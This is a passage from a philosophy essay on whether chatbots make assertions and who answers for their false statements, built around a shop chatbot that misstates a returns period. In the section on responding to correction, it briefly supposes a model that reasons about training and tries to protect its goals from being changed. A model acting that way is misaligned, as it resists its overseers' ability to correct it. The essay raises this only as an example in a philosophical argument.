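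### Text that nobody foresaw

Fictionalists can account for outputs that no one foresaw, because the rules of make-believe apply to whatever text appears. If cracks in a rock can form a story about three bears, then a sentence about headphones can be part of a game of make-believe even if no one wrote, expected or approved it.

The drawback is that the commitments also exist only within the make-believe. The friendly assistant can defend the claim or take it back, but this binds nobody outside the conversation. On Mallory's account, the assistant, not the shop, told the customer 60 days. When she says "But you told me" at the counter, she is treating a shop employee as though the employee were the assistant character.

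Clark and Fischer think that people see most social robots as acting on the authority of a principal, as a bakery's server does. When a robot tutor makes mistakes, a student may blame the tutor but hold the school or the robotics company responsible. Someone can also make a real statement through a pretense. If an actress playing Snow White at Disneyland tells visitors that the park closes at ten, they can fairly say that the park told them so. The cases are not quite parallel, because the actress has intentions and the chatbot may have none. But fictionalists still need separate arguments against the proxy view to show that nobody speaks through the character.

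The shop could still owe her something if fictionalism is true. Voinea and colleagues, who are fictionalists, argue that AI companies can be morally responsible for harm from replies that nobody could have predicted, because they can foresee the general kind of harm and can change the system after release. The same reasoning might apply to a shop that could have expected some wrong answers about returns and did little to prevent them. But the shop would be responsible for carelessness, not for going back on its word, and that could affect whether she is owed the refund. If she read the reply in the first week and kept the headphones because of it, she lost the refund through the shop's carelessness. If she first asked on day 40, she had already missed the deadline, and the false answer led to little more than a wasted trip to the shop. In that case, she would have a claim to the refund only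 if someone had really told her she had 60 days.

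## Views on which machines nearly assert or do not assert at all

Butlin and Viebahn argue that a speaker can assert something only if it has something to lose by getting things wrong. A sales assistant who keeps misstating the returns period, for example, will find that customers stop believing her, and she will probably mind. They conclude that existing chatbots assert nothing, so on their view the headphones shop's chatbot did not tell the customer that she had 60 days. Stone and Stojnić's defence of chatbot meaning doesn't answer this argument, because the argument doesn't deny that the chatbot's sentence has a meaning.

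### Something to lose

The argument has two requirements and applies them to two kinds of model:

1. Anything that can assert produces outputs with descriptive functions.
2. Anything that can assert is open to sanction by those it interacts with, because assertion is a social practice with norms.
3. Language models without fine-tuning do not produce outputs with descriptive functions.
4. Models that developers have fine-tuned for correctness or "groundedness" may produce such outputs, but nobody can sanction them.
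5. So neither kind of model can assert.

The third step is plausible because a model without fine-tuning works as intended if its text is a likely continuation of the prompt. "The Earth is flat" is a likely continuation of a flat-earther's blog post, and being false does not make it a worse continuation.

The second step concerns what puts a norm of assertion in force. On the repaired definition of quasi-assertion, the shop could do this by putting the chatbot on its returns page. For Butlin and Viebahn, the norm binds a speaker only if other people can penalise that speaker for breaking it. As Williams and Bayne report the view, this takes three things:

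- The people who deal with the speaker keep track of its credibility.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do so.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker, because it goes against the speaker's interests.

Users can keep track of a chatbot's credibility, and the customer will trust this one less next time. Butlin and Viebahn also think that some chatbots might be sensitive to such judgements, since developers use people's ratings to shape what a model produces. This seems a little generous, because the people who rated the model's replies are not the people who ask it about headphones. The customer's loss of trust doesn't change the model unless somebody collects her complaint and trains the model on it.

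According to Butlin and Viebahn, the requirement that chatbots clearly fail is having interests. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After a certain number of presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its credibility and it responds, but it seems implausible that it asserts anything or that pressing the button punishes it. They offer no full theory of interests, but suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or to care about some properties of itself or its surroundings. They saw little reason to think that chatbots met either condition.

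The thermometer example only weakly supports the claim that assertion requires interests. Williams and Bayne point out that a thermometer also cannot explain or defend a reading, switch from informing to joking, or understand what it displays. If it had all these abilities, it would be less obvious that it asserted nothing, even if it still had no interests.

Another doubt concerns speakers with nothing to lose. A dying man who tells his family where he buried the money has surely asserted something, although he won't live to lose their trust. Butlin and Viebahn can answer that a speaker need only be capable of being sanctioned. The man, unlike the thermometer, has this capacity because he has cared all his life about whether people believed him.

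In *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?* (2025), the computational linguist David Schlangen reaches a similar conclusion from the idea of commitment. Schlangen argues that something is not a commitment if breaking it can have no consequences for whoever made it. Users may drop a bad chatbot and its developer may retrain it, but Schlangen answers that this provides some semblance of accountability only in aggregate. A shop might replace its chatbot after a hundred complaints, but that is unlike telling off a shop assistant for what she told one customer.

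Schlangen also explains why this matters to people outside the conversation. Someone who repeats a claim can normally pass a challenge back to the person who told her. If the customer tells a friend that the shop allows 60 days and he asks how she knows, she will refer him to the chatbot, but the challenge stops there, leaving her answerable for a claim she thought someone else was backing.

### Responding to correction and minding it

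Butlin and Viebahn wrote before most of today's systems existed. If a later model reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions in training would shape future models, and tried to protect goals it believed its developers wanted, it would differ from the thermometer, which recalibrates without representing what recalibration will change.

Such reasoning would make it harder to dismiss the idea that the model cared about something, but it wouldn't show that the model met Butlin and Viebahn's last condition. The model might be producing what a character in its position would think, as Shanahan's account of role-play suggests. Even if it cared about its successors' goals, it might not care whether a customer believed what it said about headphones. Losing her trust would be bad for it only if her distrust made retraining more likely and retraining threatened something it cared about.

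So a system can be very sensitive to correction without having any interests that correction affects. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, draws a related distinction between responding to norms and owning them. Language models respond to norms by adjusting and repairing their outputs when someone challenges them. To own a norm, they would have to treat their claims as commitments for which others can hold them accountable, and Leighton thinks they don't. Monti, in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, similarly grants that chatbots adapt to what users type, but denies that they reflect on norms and change course the way a communicative agent must.

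Something can have interests without taking responsibility for any claim. A dog that keeps barking at nothing may lose its owner's attention, and this may be bad for the dog, but the dog has not taken responsibility for a claim about burglars. Similarly, a future chatbot that turned out to be conscious would meet Butlin and Viebahn's condition about interests, but it might still be unable to take responsibility for what it says.

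Butlin and Viebahn allow that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions for them, and Löhr counts the two among the philosophers who assign responsibility for a chatbot to its owners. On their view, if anyone told the customer 60 days, it was a human speaker or the shop. The argument about sanctions doesn't establish whether the shop did so.

### Proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne think that this kind of argument proves less than its proponents claim. They take seriously the thesis that chatbots can assert and that some of their current outputs are assertions. They point to the functions of chatbots' outputs, the contrast between answering a question and telling a story, and chatbots' ability to defend or withdraw a claim. Even people who make the standard complaint that chatbots "hallucinate" assume that chatbots present some falsehoods as facts.

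Williams and Bayne describe four objections to the thesis. The first is that asserting a sentence requires understanding it, and a system that has encountered the world only as text may not understand words like "red" or "feathery". The second is that an asserter also needs suitable beliefs and intentions, since someone testing a microphone can say "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad", and understand it, without asserting it. The third is that, on theories like Grice's, a speaker must also be able to think about other people's minds. The fourth is that an asserter must stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion, and Butlin and Viebahn's argument is an objection of this kind.

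Williams and Bayne find strong arguments both for and against the thesis that chatbots can assert. They try to reconcile these arguments by looking at how children learn to talk. A child who can take a few hesitant steps is neither simply a walker nor simply a non-walker, and they see no more reason to expect a sharp line between asserting and not asserting. They call the in-between stage proto-assertion. A proto-asserter has only some of the features of an asserter, or has them only in a partial and faltering way.

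This conflicts with Green and Michel's view that asserting and promising don't come in degrees. The comparison with walking does not refute them on its own, because a skill can develop gradually even if each attempt either succeeds or fails. A beginner at archery slowly gets better, but each arrow hits the target or misses it. Williams and Bayne have a better reason, which is that what goes into a single utterance can itself be partial. A toddler who points at a picture and says "dino!" may have a very confused idea of what a dinosaur is. Understanding, belief, awareness of other minds and a grasp of norms all seem to come in degrees, and chatbots appear to have a different mixture of them from toddlers:

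| What assertion may require | Toddlers | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Know the things around them, but have a poor grasp of many words | Handle the connections between words well, but fall short of a full grasp of them |
| Beliefs and intentions | Have states that may not be full beliefs or intentions | Have internal states that track truth or direct a task |
| Awareness of other minds | Develop this greatly before they start school | Gave brittle performances in the tests that Williams and Bayne cite |
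| Relation to norms | Learn from "that's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros" | Mostly conform, and sometimes respond to correction |

Some of the chatbot entries rest on evidence other than conversation. On understanding, Williams and Bayne note that blind people can partly grasp "red" from how it relates to other words, and that leading chatbots now process images and sound as well as text. On intentions, they cite experiments by Todd and colleagues, who found patterns of activity inside language models that stand for a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. The experimenters could make a model start or stop doing the task by altering these patterns. The patterns resemble intentions in directing behavior, but a pattern that stands for "give the opposite" is very different from an intention to inform somebody.

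Butlin and Viebahn's result then looks like a score of two out of three on sanctions, which Williams and Bayne count as evidence of proto-assertion. They don't claim that chatbots resemble toddlers in general, and they think it plausible that toddlers are closer to full assertion. A toddler will also grow into a speaker, whereas the shop's chatbot will stay as it is until somebody replaces it. So "proto" has to describe a machine's place in a series, from answerphones to whatever comes later, rather than a stage in its development.

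On this view, the chatbot proto-asserted that the customer had 60 days. A proto-assertion needs no human speaker, and Williams and Bayne also reject the proxy view of general-purpose chatbots. But it is unclear how far a proto-assertion commits anyone. If a child says "zoo!" after visiting a farm, her father may correct her, but he won't complain that she broke her word. The customer wants more than a correction, and for that she would still need a person or company answerable for the sentence.

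### Two prefixes

"Proto" and "quasi" both suggest something short of assertion, and Williams and Bayne call quasi-testimony a cousin of proto-assertion. Freiman and Miller's definition mostly concerns the output, whereas proto-assertion depends on the speaker's capacities. A computer's gate announcement or the date printed on a photograph can therefore be a quasi-assertion, but neither comes close to proto-assertion, because the machine understands nothing and cannot defend what it produced. The toddler's "zoo!" is a proto-assertion but not a quasi-assertion, because she is not a machine designed to answer questions.

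The 60-day sentence can be both. Calling it a quasi-assertion explains why the customer may criticise it as baseless, and calling it a proto-assertion indicates how much the chatbot has in common with the assistant she might have asked. Williams and Bayne also regard proto-assertion as distinct from assertion, as toddling is from walking, but take Freiman and Miller to treat quasi-assertion as a kind of assertion. Freiman and Miller's wording is ambiguous on this point, so the more reliable difference is that only quasi-assertion applies to loudspeakers.

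### Cooperation and respect

Some philosophers think that chatbots are not even on the way to asserting. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, starts from another idea of Grice's, that conversation is a joint undertaking. Someone has what Almotahari calls discursive respect for a conversational partner if she is disposed to give the partner's goal its proper weight in deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. A sales assistant who checks the policy because the customer needs the right number has it. The argument then runs:

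1. A speaker cannot be cooperative without discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they cannot speak cooperatively.
4. To assert, one must be able to pass on knowledge as people do in fully successful assertions.
5. Nobody can do that without being able to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day language models cannot assert.

Almotahari defends the second step by arguing that users owe chatbots no discursive respect in return. In a joint undertaking, someone who benefits from a partner's respect and gives none back is free-riding. Suppose a man at a station asks a lost-looking stranger whether she needs help, then walks off in the middle of her answer, saying he was only curious. He has treated her badly. But a user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is still producing a reply owes it no apology. If the chatbot had been showing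 discursive respect, Almotahari argues, the user would have owed it some in return. Some people do feel they should be polite to chatbots, which Almotahari compares to players' discomfort at hurting a virtual dog in a video game.

Another reason the user owes the chatbot nothing may be that closing the tab cannot hurt it. Almotahari suggests that disrespect cannot make language models feel small or threaten their picture of themselves. But an adviser could take great trouble over other people's questions and still be immune to insult. Even if people owed her no respect because she couldn't be hurt, it would be strange to conclude that she had never cared about their questions. The closed tab therefore seems to be a better test of whether users can wrong a chatbot than of whether the chatbot takes their goals into account.

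Almotahari also poses a dilemma for quasi-assertion. Either it passes on knowledge through cooperation, in which case language models cannot quasi-assert, or it passes on knowledge in a different way from human assertion. Freiman and Miller could accept the second alternative, since they use the prefix "quasi-" to mark that machines assert differently from people. The dilemma is more troubling for anyone who says that the airport computer and the employee inform passengers in the same way.

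The argument also rules out assertion by very young children. Almotahari reserves "assertion" for a technical category, and says that adults manage small children in conversation and don't blame them for being uncooperative. Williams and Bayne could agree that a toddler is not yet a full partner in conversation and still want a word for what she does, so part of this disagreement is about terminology. In the headphones case, Almotahari holds that the chatbot did not give the customer its word, though a correct reply might have informed her as a reliable clock does. If she has anyone's word about the 60 days, it must be a human speaker's or the shop's, and the argument leaves open whether she has it.

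### Thinking about other minds

Another argument that machines do not assert depends on what language models can learn from text. Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, begins with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's view that nobody can learn what causes what from correlations alone. Tiehen gives the example of the Spanish city of Murcia, where records from 1600 to 1836 show that the probability of rain on a given day was 71 per cent higher if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. Prayer might have caused the rain, but the economists who studied the records think long droughts led people to pray and also tended to come before rain. The correlation is the same either way, so a system must start with some causal assumptions to tell which explanation is right, and Pearl thinks standard language models have none.

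Tiehen then adds that understanding minds means having a causal theory of them. Such a theory includes, for example, the claims that fear makes people run away and that beliefs and desires combine to produce actions. A system that does not understand causes cannot have such a theory, so it has no concept of belief. But a Gricean asserter needs intentions about other people's beliefs. Tiehen concludes that language models cannot assert, even if they have other kinds of intentions.

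The premise about causes is vulnerable because Pearl's point is about learning from passive observation. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model may change a program, run it and get a score that depends on the result, which is closer to intervening than to observing. The premise about intentions is also doubtful. Williams and Bayne cite evidence that adults in conversation often rely on shortcuts cruder than the reasoning Grice's theory requires.

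Tiehen acknowledges that language models do fairly well on standard tests of reasoning about minds, but proposes that they use a different mechanism from people. A recent experiment gives this idea some support. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which could be true but are absurd to assert. This is Moore's paradox, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. In one version, a teacher asks pupils to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds that she doesn't believe it, which is sensible. With reasoning mode on, the models accepted such sentences 53 percentage points more often when Robin was reading than when she was asserting. For an ordinary sentence, the reading scene raised acceptance by only 6 points. So most of the models distinguished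 asserting something from reading it out.

The experimenters then asked each model what a speaker in a given state of mind could say and, separately, what state of mind could lie behind a given sentence. A listener who worked out meanings by thinking about speakers should give matching answers, but the models did not. They answered that if Robin had evidence that the gate was closed but believed that it was open, she would say only that it wasn't closed. Yet they also gave this state of mind as one that could lie behind the paradoxical sentence. Their written reasoning suggested that they were recalling a rule about the paradox, and some named Moore in more than 89 per cent of cases.

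One would expect this result if the models had learned about assertion from philosophy texts but didn't use that knowledge to think about Robin. But the result concerns how models judge other speakers, not how they answer customers. Eleven of the twelve models also had openly available weights, so the strongest commercial models might do better. Williams and Bayne could also count recalling a rule as part of partially grasping assertion's norms.

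If Tiehen is right, the chatbot performed no speech act when it produced the 60-day sentence. It is also harder to treat the shop as the speaker than it is on Butlin and Viebahn's view. Even Paterson's union spoke through a negotiator who had the communicative intention. Nobody had that intention in the headphones case, so a strict Gricean should say that nobody told the customer anything.

### Whether the theories are too human

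In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Cappelen and Dever discuss theories that define assertion by a rule or by commitment. They predict that such theories will turn out to be parochial because philosophers built them around human speakers, so they would expect denials that machines assert to reveal more about the theories than about machines. They think theorists should abstract from the human details until they have a notion of assertion that fits machines, and that the result would also be a better theory of human assertion. They suggest, for example, expecting assertion to be whatever maximises the audience's knowledge, which makes Williamson's knowledge norm tempting.

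Williams and Bayne reply that Cappelen and Dever have neither worked out the more abstract theory nor shown that it would be better than the existing ones. They doubt that anyone will. The prediction also needs some account of which human details are dispensable. When email arrived, anyone who had defined a letter as ink on paper sent from one person to another had to drop the ink and paper from the definition, but could keep the sender. Intentions about other people's intentions may be dispensable, like the ink, since toddlers and tired adults seem to manage without them. Being answerable for what one has said is more like the sender, because without it, it would be hard to explain why people ask for someone's word.

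If a theory of the kind Cappelen and Dever predict succeeded, the chatbot itself could have asserted, without a human speaker, that the customer had 60 days. She could then say literally that the chatbot had told her she had 60 days, but she would still have to persuade the shop to honour a statement that, on this theory, the shop might not have made.

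## Which party speaks: developer, deployer or user

Even if a chatbot asserts nothing itself, somebody may have spoken through it, but defenders of the proxy view have to identify the speaker. Williams and Bayne doubt that they usually can. In Nickel's story, anyone who wonders about the flour can trace the purchase back to Lisa's father. Williams and Bayne object that in a typical conversation with a chatbot, nobody clearly plays the father's part. Following Freiman, they point out that your brother is speaking when Siri reads out his text message, whereas an algorithm composes a chatbot's reply with no direct human involvement.

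That contrast is not enough by itself, because principals often don't choose the words spoken for them. Paterson's union learned only afterwards what its negotiator had accepted. It was her principal because it had appointed her, so to find a chatbot's principal we should look for someone who appointed it. Williams and Bayne accept that such appointments may exist in some cases, as when a police department endorses in advance whatever its machines tell drivers. They object that limiting the proxy view to these cases makes it less interesting, since it was mostly general-purpose chatbots that made people wonder whether machines assert. They anticipate the best reply in a footnote, where they allow that defenders may see the limited scope as "a feature, rather than a bug". The reply is good because a theory of speaking for others should imply that there is no principal where nobody made an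 appointment.

Williams and Bayne's second objection, a dilemma they take from Butlin and Viebahn, applies even where there is a principal. A chatbot seems too sophisticated to be a mere conduit but not sophisticated enough to be a representative. But conduits can differ greatly in what they do. A dentist can tell patients that the practice closes at five by hanging a sign on the door, or through booking software that also works out who can come on Tuesday. The software does far more than the sign, yet both messages are the dentist's. So a defender of the proxy view can agree with Williams and Bayne about everything a chatbot can do and still hold that somebody else is responsible for the result. However, the proxy view then no longer explains why chatbots seem like speakers in their own right.

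### What would count as an appointment

The developer has more influence than anyone on how the model writes, but it knows neither the conversation nor the business. Training a model is also different from appointing it to speak on one's behalf. A secretarial college shapes how its graduates write letters, but it isn't the speaker when they write for their employers. Garcia-Godinez's rule that principals can transfer only powers they have also counts against treating the developer as the speaker, since the developer has no power to set the shop's returns terms and cannot pass that power to a machine.

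A developer could become the principal by vouching for the model's answers. Sparrow and Flenady think that a designer or manufacturer can vouch for a machine, and that others may rely on this assurance if whoever gives it is in a good position to judge whether the machine works properly. They also warn against holding people to claims they never asserted, including people who have no idea how the machine arrived at an answer. A developer that advertises a model as generally reliable has vouched for its general reliability, but not for each sentence it produces.

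The deployer looks much more like someone appointing a proxy. It chooses the task, writes the instructions and puts its name on the page. The name matters because a principal has to be speaking to somebody. If a shop used the same chatbot with the same instructions only to brief its own staff, it would not be telling its customers anything.

That point also limits when the user can be the principal. In a private chat, the user is the audience, so making her the principal would mean that she told herself she had 60 days. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes a lawsuit, *Garcia*, in which the complaint held Character.AI responsible for its chatbots' words, while the company implied in its motion to dismiss that the user was responsible. A user's prompts help cause a reply, but that does not make her its speaker. The company's motion also relied on users' right to receive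 the chatbot's "speech", which leaves unclear whose speech it is.

A user becomes a better candidate for speaker when the text goes to someone else. She might appoint the machine beforehand, for example to shop for her. According to Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says “I Agree,” Who’s Consenting?*, an agent's agreement binds the user only if the agent has a mandate that is enforceable against third parties and the user had a chance to review and correct the order. An electronic certificate might record that X may spend up to €100 on behalf of Y. Few people give an appointment with such a definite scope to the chatbot that helps them with their emails.

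### The shop's chatbot and the general-purpose assistant

The headphones customer read the chatbot's 60-day sentence on a page that carried the shop's name and invited questions about returns. The developer's name may not have appeared there. The shop can also correct the sentence, by writing to her or by changing the chatbot's instructions. If anyone is the principal, it is the shop, but that leaves open whether the shop's appointment of the chatbot as its proxy covers a figure that nobody foresaw.

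Suppose she had instead asked a general-purpose assistant about the shop's returns policy and got the same sentence. The page would name the assistant and perhaps the company that runs it. That company is often both developer and deployer, as *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) notes of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it is at least a candidate for the speaker. But the company has no position on headphone returns, and she wouldn't expect it to have one. If two people ask the same question in the same minute, one may get "30" and the other "60". The shop's human assistants could contradict each other too, but she could check the written policy to see which of them had stated the shop's position correctly. An encyclopaedia publisher takes positions on thousands of subjects because its editors approve the articles, but nobody approves the assistant's replies.

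No one is well placed to correct the statement, either. The customer can challenge it in the chat, and the assistant may withdraw it. The developer can retrain the model and the shop can display its policy more clearly, but neither is likely to contact the person who read the wrong figure.

Löhr uses a similar case against the proxy view as a whole. He imagines Alexa 2.0, a household assistant that keeps learning after its owner unpacks it. He thinks it would be inappropriate to hold Amazon responsible if the assistant wrongly reports that the sun is shining, or if the owner asks it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon must answer for selling a defective product, but the product isn't defective if it is still learning. Löhr concludes that there is a gap in responsibility, because a false statement wrongs the particular person who heard it, and no human or company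 owes her an answer for it. He favors broadening our notion of responsibility so that it applies to the chatbot.

The weather example supports only the conclusion that Amazon is not the principal for remarks about the weather. Löhr accepts that Amazon is the principal when Alexa takes an order for chocolate, so the same machine can have a principal for some sentences but not for others. A general-purpose assistant that states the price of its own subscription is in much the same position as the shop's chatbot, because the company that runs the assistant sets the price.

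### An email that nobody read

Now suppose the customer emails the shop. The owner has a model draft a reply, which tells her she has 60 days, and he sends it without reading it. The email carries his name and doesn't mention a model. He can correct it by sending another email.

The email fits Butlin and Viebahn's point that people can use AI systems to make proxy assertions. They think a representative who interprets her principal's position is, unlike a chatbot, open to sanction. The model can therefore supply the text only as a conduit, and if the email asserts anything, the assertion is the owner's.

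If the owner had read the draft before sending it, he would have adopted it, as a client adopts a ghostwriter's text, and committed himself only to those words. A spokesperson would have committed him to whatever she said within her authority, and he would have had no chance to reject her words beforehand. Sending a draft unread resembles both cases. The owner releases one particular text, but he knows no more about its contents than if he had let the model send messages on its own. People can bind themselves by signing contracts they haven't read, and Peirce's comparison of asserting to signing a contract suggests that the owner has asserted the 60-day limit. A Gricean would be less sure, since the owner intended only to convey whatever the draft contained.

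Cousens, in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, raises the same difficulty for emailed promises, orders and job offers. If their force depends on a speaker's intention, people who can't tell whether a human wrote an email can't tell whether they have received an offer. Cousens proposes to ground force in what an utterance adds to the "conversational score", roughly a running record of what the people in a conversation have put forward and can take for granted. This fits how people treat a job offer, which a candidate can accept without asking who typed it. But the score also has to record who put each thing forward, and the 60 days are attributed to the owner because his name is on the email.

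The owner's email can commit him and still be worth less to its reader than one he wrote himself. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), does not want AI-written emails about philosophy. He argues that an expert's decision to write a text is itself evidence that the view in it is worth thinking about. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a forum post, argues instead that people who publicly assert something should stake some reputation on it. The owner has staked his reputation on the 60-day figure, but the email is poor evidence that he looked up the policy. The customer wants a refund, so she mostly needs his commitment, whereas a philosopher reading an argument may care more about the evidence.

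*Authorship without writing* takes a more favourable view of people who use models to produce complete drafts. It argues that, under certain conditions, they resemble the senior author of a scientific paper, who may not write a word of it but guides the project and vouches for its integrity. The owner, by contrast, vouched without guiding anything. If the customer complains, his reply that the model wrote the email is at best an excuse. Sparrow and Flenady say the same of anyone who vouches for a machine and then pleads that "the machine said so", because this gives no reason to think the claim is true.

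A sender can avoid adopting a text by quoting it. Carrigan's *Don't be a meat proxy for an LLM* reproduces a complaint about people who answer a question by pasting in a giant reply from Anthropic's chatbot, headed "Claude said". Such a person asserts that Claude produced the text, and perhaps suggests that it is worth reading. If the developer isn't the principal either, nobody has vouched for its contents.

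People may not always know whether they are quoting, adopting or appointing. In *Communicative surrogates and the ethics of LLM-mediated communication*, Seberger, Datta Gupta and colleagues (2026) interviewed academic workers about ChatGPT in its early days. The interviewees were less concerned about whether it was correct than about what kind of participant it had become. Seberger and colleagues argue that such systems are so easy to use that they drift from one task to another, and delegation can turn into substitution without any clear signal. The shop's owner might begin by having a model correct his spelling and end by letting it answer his customers, without ever deciding that it should speak for him.

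### A model inside another company's product

A price-comparison website might use the same model through a developer interface, which lets its software send requests to another company's model. Beside a picture of the headphones, the website prints the model's answer, "Opened headphones can be returned within 60 days." The developer runs the model, and the website decides what to ask it and where to put the answer. *IDs for AI Systems* notes that deployers can form chains, in which one company runs a system for a second company, which modifies it and serves it to the public.

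The website's name is on the page, and its operator can take the sentence down. The developer could cut off the website's access to the model but may never see the page. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places responsibility similarly for AI agents, by which it means software that coordinates an outside language model and other tools. It treats the agent, rather than the model's provider, as the "focal point" of responsibility for the service, and it regards the agent as a proxy for the intent of its author or designer. It also requires the agent to reject false results from its tools.

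The website is therefore the principal. Adding "powered by" and the developer's name wouldn't change this, just as naming the mill on a bakery's menu wouldn't make the miller answerable for the menu. The shop isn't the principal either, although the sentence is about its policy. If the customer shows the page at the counter, the shop can truthfully say that it never told her that and that she should complain to the website.

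### "May make mistakes"

Some chatbot notices cancel an assertion. Character.AI warns that everything its characters say is made up, which implies, like the word "novel" on a book's cover, that nobody is putting the replies forward as true. Chatbots often come with a notice that they may make mistakes, which implies almost the opposite, because a reply can be mistaken only if it was supposed to be right. Similarly, an author can admit in the preface that a book must contain errors and still assert every sentence in it.

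The notice might instead weaken the assertion, as "I guess" does. But "I guess" hedges a particular claim, while a notice under the chat window applies equally to every reply, so it gives the customer no special reason to doubt the 60 days. It does give her a general reason to check, which seems to matter more when she has a better source. She can consult a historian if she has asked a general-purpose assistant about medieval history. When she asks the shop's chatbot about returns, the better source is the shop itself, which can hardly claim not to know its own policy.

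Löhr's imaginary manual for Alexa 2.0 contains a stronger warning. Owners should not expect the device to get everything right immediately, and they must use it for at least a year before they can return it. This helps to explain why Amazon isn't responsible for a false remark about the sun. But the warning is effective partly because Amazon sold a device that learns and never offered to guarantee what it says about the weather. The warning would do much less to relieve Amazon of responsibility for a false statement about Amazon's own delivery charges.

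Many notices only limit liability. A shop could print "We accept no liability for losses caused by errors" under its written returns policy and still be asserting the policy. The notice might release the shop from paying compensation, but not from the duty to defend what it has said or take it back. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* holds that a user who agrees to a provider's terms takes over responsibility for safe use, except for serious bugs. Such terms could also come with a product that produces no language, such as a chainsaw, so they are not evidence about whether anyone has spoken.

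The notice "Replies from this assistant are not statements by the shop" would help the shop most, because it denies that the shop appointed the assistant to speak for it. That might work on a clearly marked experimental page. On the returns page, it would be like having a human assistant at the returns desk wear a badge reading "I do not speak for this shop", and customers could reasonably question why the shop had put her there. How courts treat such notices is a separate question, but Nickel expects legal decisions about automated agreements to affect how seriously people take what machines tell them.

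### Where there is no principal

On the proxy view, a machine speaks for a principal when a person or company presents its text to others as their own word, as the shop, the sender of the email and the comparison website do. Most replies from general-purpose assistants have no such principal. The clearest example is a model that someone runs on her own computer, which *IDs for AI Systems* calls decentralized deployment. The developer may not know that she exists, she is her own deployer, and nobody else reads the replies. If "60 days" appears on her screen, nobody has told her so through the model. A defender of the proxy view can accept that conclusion, or describe the reply as quasi-assertion, proto-assertion or make-believe.

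## Whether general authorization covers statements nobody foresaw

The headphones shop is the best candidate for the chatbot's principal, but nobody there approved the figure 60. Defenders of the proxy view can answer that nobody had to, because the shop gave the chatbot blanket authorization, which means advance permission to speak on a range of matters. Their argument runs:

1. A principal can authorize a proxy to make statements on a range of matters, without approving them one by one.
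2. By putting the chatbot on its returns page, the shop authorized it to make statements about returns.
3. "You can return opened headphones within 60 days" is a statement about returns.
4. So the shop asserted to the customer that she had 60 days.

Assertion, commitment and liability usually occur together, but they are different. Being committed to a claim means having to defend it or take it back, and being liable for it means having to make good the harm it does. In Green and Michel's example, a woman said that Biden would tackle the pandemic if he won. Once he had won, she was committed to the claim that he would tackle it, though she had never asserted that. A dog's owner can be liable for a bite without having asserted anything. A man who tells a stranger the wrong time has asserted it and ought to correct it, but he probably doesn't owe her the fare if she misses her train as a result.

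### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is true of human proxies, as the union's negotiator and Ludwig's example of a power of attorney show. But permission to speak on a subject does not by itself make every sentence on that subject the principal's assertion. On Garcia-Godinez's account, for example, the proxy must also stay within the power the principal transferred. So the argument also needs the premise that the principal asserts whatever an authorized proxy states within its range.

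Premise 2 is about what the shop did when it set up the chatbot. The shop could say it authorized the chatbot only to pass on the written policy. With a human assistant, this would seldom be a complete answer. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that human agents often lack full instructions, so the law gives them implied authority to do whatever they reasonably understand their task to require. If a customer has lost the box and the policy doesn't mention boxes, a human assistant can work out what her manager would want. But it is disputed whether a chatbot understands its task, so implied authority is a shaky basis for premise 2.

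Ostensible authority suits the case better. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes it as arising when the principal's words or conduct led an outsider to think that the agent had authority, and the outsider reasonably relied on this, even if the principal never expressly granted it. The customer could see the shop's name and its invitation to ask about returns, but not the instructions behind the page. However, ostensible authority determines when a principal is bound, and people can be bound by statements they never made. It therefore better supports the claim that the shop is committed to the 60 days than the claim that it asserted them.

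In either case, only the shop's own conduct can bind it. *Empty Commitments* (2026), which examines AI agents' promises to users, cites a standard result that one agent cannot directly commit another. If a chatbot replies "A colleague will call you back" and has no way to arrange the call, the promise is empty. The 60-day sentence would be just as empty if the shop had done nothing to back it.

Premise 3 depends on how one describes the range, though it seems trivial. If the shop authorized answers about returns, the 60-day sentence is within the range. If the shop authorized only answers that match its policy, that sentence falls outside, along with every other mistake about the policy. The narrower description would make the authorization nearly useless to the customer, because she would have to look up the policy she was asking about to tell whether an answer was the shop's.

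Ludwig's account is closer to the narrow description than it first appears, because it lets a principal disown details that the principal left open. Suppose the chatbot says that the lost box doesn't matter. The shop can disown this answer because it had no view about boxes. It can also disown "60 days", because that contradicts the time limit it wanted to convey. This leaves the shop committed to little more than restatements of its policy and whatever follows from them, so the authorization is hardly a blanket one.

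### Domains, conditionals and silence

Lackey's idea of authority over a subject would supply the missing premise. The shop would have asserted what the chatbot said about 60 days because the chatbot had authority to speak about returns, just as the Philip Morris spokesperson had authority to speak about the safety of smoking. But Lackey also requires that the spokesperson intend to convey something. Extending her account to the chatbot means dropping that requirement, and the shop could then have made the assertion even if nobody involved meant to tell the customer anything about 60 days.

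Alternatively, the shop might have performed one general speech act in advance, "Whatever it answers about returns, I assert." As in the Biden example, the general claim is that any answer the chatbot gives about returns is true. When the chatbot answers "60 days", the shop is therefore committed to 60 days. But Green and Michel explicitly deny that a speaker in this position has asserted what follows from the general claim, so "I assert" is too strong.

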